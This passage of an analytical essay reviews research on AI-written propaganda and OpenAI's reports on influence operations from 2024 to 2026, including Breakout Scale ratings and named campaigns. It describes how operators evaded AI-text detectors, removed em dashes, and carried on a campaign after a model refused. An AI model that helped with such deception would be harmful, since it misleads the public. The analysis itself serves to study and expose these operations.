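Experiments suggest that AI-written propaganda can be persuasive, so unconvincing writing may not explain the campaigns' failure. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six real articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write new ones making the same points. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults on claims such as that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda.

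GPT-3's articles did better with a little human help. When the researchers discarded two of the 18 articles because they had missed the point, agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly different from the original. When they improved the instructions and kept only the best of three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. GPT-3 was already an old model when OpenAI published its report in 2024, so operators had access to better writing by then.

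Most of the 2024 campaigns relied at least partly on short comments. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing these in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They showed 1,200 people posts from two American disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 election and COVID-19. Some people saw identical copies of a message, others saw versions paraphrased by an OpenAI model, and a control group saw other messages. Compared with the control group, the paraphrased posts made people think that more of the public agreed with the campaigns' broad claims. Identical copies had no significant effect on how much public agreement people perceived.

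The direct difference between paraphrases and copies was not significant, even though that result looks like an advantage for AI. Neither kind of post significantly raised belief in the claims across the whole sample, but an exploratory analysis found some effect of the paraphrases among Republicans. The clearest advantage of the paraphrases was that software for spotting AI-written text largely failed to recognise them.

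In both experiments, the researchers showed every participant the text. A real campaign has to find its own readers, and the 2024 operators mostly failed to do so. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises persuasion research for neglecting this problem, since a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as how much it persuades each of them. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale.

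AI may be more persuasive in conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models were more persuasive than experts. OpenAI reported almost no use of AI for conversation in the five campaigns of 2024. The nearest case was Bad Grammar, whose operators used the models to write what looked like private messages to another Telegram user. Based on the texts, OpenAI thought that user was a cryptocurrency scammer.

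## What have OpenAI's later reports shown?

OpenAI kept its promise to publish more reports. Many of the operations it exposed after May 2024 drew as little attention as the first five, but a few got articles into real news outlets. In October 2026, the company rated an operation 5 on the Breakout Scale for the first time. By then its reports covered much more than propaganda.

### How the series grew

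In its first follow-up, in August 2024, OpenAI said it had banned accounts tied to Storm-2035, an Iranian network that wrote about the American presidential election on websites posing as news outlets. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. In October 2024, the company said it had disrupted over 20 operations since the start of the year, including some by hackers.

OpenAI's reports began covering scams in February 2025. In one case, OpenAI later recalled, the scammers often made contact by replying to posts about golf from American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The company also exposed Chinese users who wanted to use openly available models to monitor social media.

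OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presented ten cases. Six involved influence operations, and the others covered hacking, a scam and a deceptive scheme involving IT workers. One of the six was Storm-2035, which OpenAI had banned less than a year earlier. A second report with the same title followed in October 2025. Its subjects included Chinese government entities that had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other people they considered high-risk.

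Another operation returned that month, so bans evidently had not stopped either group. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier was again targeting Africa and the United Kingdom, and was making videos with other companies' AI tools.

### The ratings in 2026

OpenAI graded most of its 2026 influence cases on the Breakout Scale.

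| Published | Operation | Likely origin | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news sites |
| February | No Bell | Russia | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| February | Fish Food | Russia | Top of 3 | Wide spread on X and Telegram, but no mainstream coverage |
| June | Tech and Tariffs | China | 1 | Posts on X that almost nobody answered |
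| August | International Burke Institute | Russia | Low 3 | Several platforms and some real followers |
| October | Dark Clark | Russia | 5 | A politician's public reaction |
| October | Bogus Bylines | Iran | 4 for articles, 2 for comments | Nearly 100 articles in outside publications |

Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. The most recent case received the highest rating, but the case with the lowest rating came only four months earlier.

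### Planted articles

Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its operators used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and then to write comments praising Rudnev or attacking the Argentine courts. One set of instructions called for each fake account to post 20 times a day. The operation's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually got fewer than ten reactions. But regional news sites in Argentina had apparently published some of the articles, which was enough to put the operation in Category 4. OpenAI could not tell how they got there.

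No Bell was the work of a user, probably in Russia, who wrote about African politics. The user told ChatGPT that one article, which argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. African news sites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. The user had asked for text without em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian site published one article in which somebody had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled.

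IUVM had also used OpenAI's models to write articles in 2024, but it published them on its own website and stayed in Category 2. Unlike IUVM, the newer operations had found other people to publish their work.

The Iranian operation Bogus Bylines did this most often. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described operators who invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that about a dozen outlets had carried nearly 100 of these articles since July 2025. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but that does not measure how many people read the articles.

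OpenAI did not name the outlets, but journalists identified some of them. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Another persona posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section where anyone can publish without review. The Middle East Monitor articles are therefore much better evidence that the operation fooled editors.

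Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians. He said it gave them English that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled a lot more to get published. This is plausible, and it fits the difference between the operation's two ratings. The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments, which drew few views or replies. Fluent English helps more with articles than with comments, because an editor may turn down a clumsily written article. Linvill's claim is still a judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI presumably has the drafts that the operators pasted into ChatGPT, and publishing a few would show how much the model improved them.

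According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI also concluded from the 30 influence operations it had exposed that those that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If "further" refers to the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because appearing in mainstream media puts an operation in Category 4. Audience figures would make the conclusion more convincing.

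### One prompt, seven tweets

Fish Food supplied posts to the network around Rybar, a pro-Russian brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Fish Food probably reached more people than Trolling Stone or No Bell, but it rates lower because OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet pick up its material.

This case also produced OpenAI's best evidence on what makes AI-written posts successful. A user generated seven tweets with a single ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text.

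The same model wrote all six tweets at the same time, and one of them went almost unseen, so being written by AI is not enough to get a text read. But the example doesn't show that AI made no difference, because any advantage or disadvantage of AI writing would have affected all six tweets. As in 2024, OpenAI published no comparison with human-written posts, though some of these accounts also posted text that had not come from its models.

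The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts do not explain the whole gap. Reposts, timing, X's recommendation system or the wording of the tweets could account for the rest. A view means only that the tweet appeared on a screen.

The same user asked for help with sales pitches for interference campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious campaign had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the campaigns on the ground.

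### Fake institutes

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a more elaborate operation, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported on researchers who said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. At least three more supposed affiliates were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and none had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

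AI had only a supporting role. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but OpenAI's models did not write its articles. Most of the posts got few views. The operation reached the low end of Category 3 with some help from its Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October, also had a research centre. The Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and the operators apparently controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The centre employed real people in the region, who seem to have done honest research without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI did not firmly attribute the operation. Antoniuk reported that the company saw possible links to an organisation that others have described as a successor to the influence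 operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

The operation earned its 5 for an incident in Peru, not for the centre. In an internal report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools while posing as the education authority in Lima, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis in the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site covered the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

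That one reaction put the operation in Category 5, but the rating does not mean that the operation relied heavily on AI. Bot Mutiny reported that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write to their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to produce campaign material. But they did use it to forge documents that were meant to look like leaks and to script audio clips, and some of this material later turned up on the internet. A number of the operation's false claims also drew fact-checks and official denials.

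OpenAI warned that the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The school event and the politician's reaction are public knowledge, but the link between the email and the event seems to depend largely on the account of the operators, who had a motive to impress their bosses. Linvill told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work, as many people do, but that in this case it helped get them caught.

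### A Chinese operator's status reports

In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI learned a great deal from these reports.

One of these reports mentioned a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That odd phrase was also the logo of revealscum[.]com, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. The match is good evidence that the user knew about that operation, and it supports Meta's earlier attribution.

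The reports suggested an effort far larger than the handful of posts OpenAI had described in 2024. The user claimed that 300 people were working on such operations in one province alone, and listed more than 100 tactics. Operators said they had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian was dead. Voice of America had reported a wave of such posts in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from the same month that called itself his funeral committee. The user also claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

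A refusal can achieve little, as the user's campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, shows. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her with negative comments and complaints from fake foreign residents. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on several platforms, next to memes that did not appear to come from its models. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with Chinese models that the teams could run on their own computers, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

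The campaign against Takaichi failed. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, although the platforms had already removed almost 200 of its accounts, by the user's own count. In another update, the user wrote that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The figure is fairly credible, since people seldom have a reason to understate their success to their superiors.

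According to the reports, harassment had caused some dissidents to lose followers, become less active or give up altogether. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but wrote that the claims "should not be taken lightly". It gave the harassment no Breakout rating.

### Criticism of OpenAI's own industry

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of Chinese accounts. OpenAI had a direct stake in the report's subject. The first group, which it named Data Center Bandwagon, probably belonged to staff of a private technology company working for provincial governments. Posing as Americans, they posted comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories.

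The second group, Tech and Tariffs, criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to a set of X accounts claiming that hackers or others had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of those claims appeared to have been generated with OpenAI's models. OpenAI made the connection because the accounts interacted with one another and, on one occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within hours. OpenAI called the claims about ChatGPT "entirely false" but gave readers no way to check this.

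Neither campaign seems to have had any effect. OpenAI placed the tariffs activity in Category 1 and found no meaningful spread of the data-centre posts, which it did not rate separately. PC Gamer wrote in the full headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". Axios also noted the apparent failure in *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), but thought the campaigns showed how pro-Chinese groups were testing AI.

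Others drew broader conclusions from the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) observed that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from the tech industry, but the word "fuel" in its headline overstated what OpenAI had found. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the report in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) to argue that some countries will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI infrastructure. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China Select Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness, but also acknowledged in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) that "there are legitimate questions about data centers".

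OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing, but this does not make its findings false. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had earlier caught Spamouflage attacking Western rare-earth companies that competed with China, so there is a precedent from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also called the American debate legitimate and was frank about the campaigns' failure.

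OpenAI's conflict of interest shows more in what it chose to emphasise. It devoted a whole report to two campaigns that almost nobody noticed, under a title about "targeting AI debates", and presented American data centres as a foundation of "democratic AI". OpenAI did not say how many accounts or posts were involved, so readers cannot tell how large the supposed interference was. A Chinese operator's use of a complaint about electricity prices is also not evidence for or against the complaint. Because the subject is so close to its business, OpenAI should have let outside researchers examine the data before it published.

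### What other AI companies have found

Anthropic and Google have published their own accounts of influence operators, which broadly agree with OpenAI's. In January 2025 Google reported that such operators used its Gemini models for research, translation and writing, with Iranian groups responsible for about three quarters of the use. It judged that AI was helping threat actors work faster and produce more, but was not giving them fundamentally new abilities. In April 2025 Anthropic described a firm that went somewhat further and used Claude to help manage fake accounts by deciding when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

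Operators also use models from more than one company. The user behind No Bell asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini. In its second 2025 report titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that an operation Anthropic had exposed that year came from the same actor as A2Z, which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The actor had either switched to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts or been using both. OpenAI's investigators made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail for them to recognise the operation.
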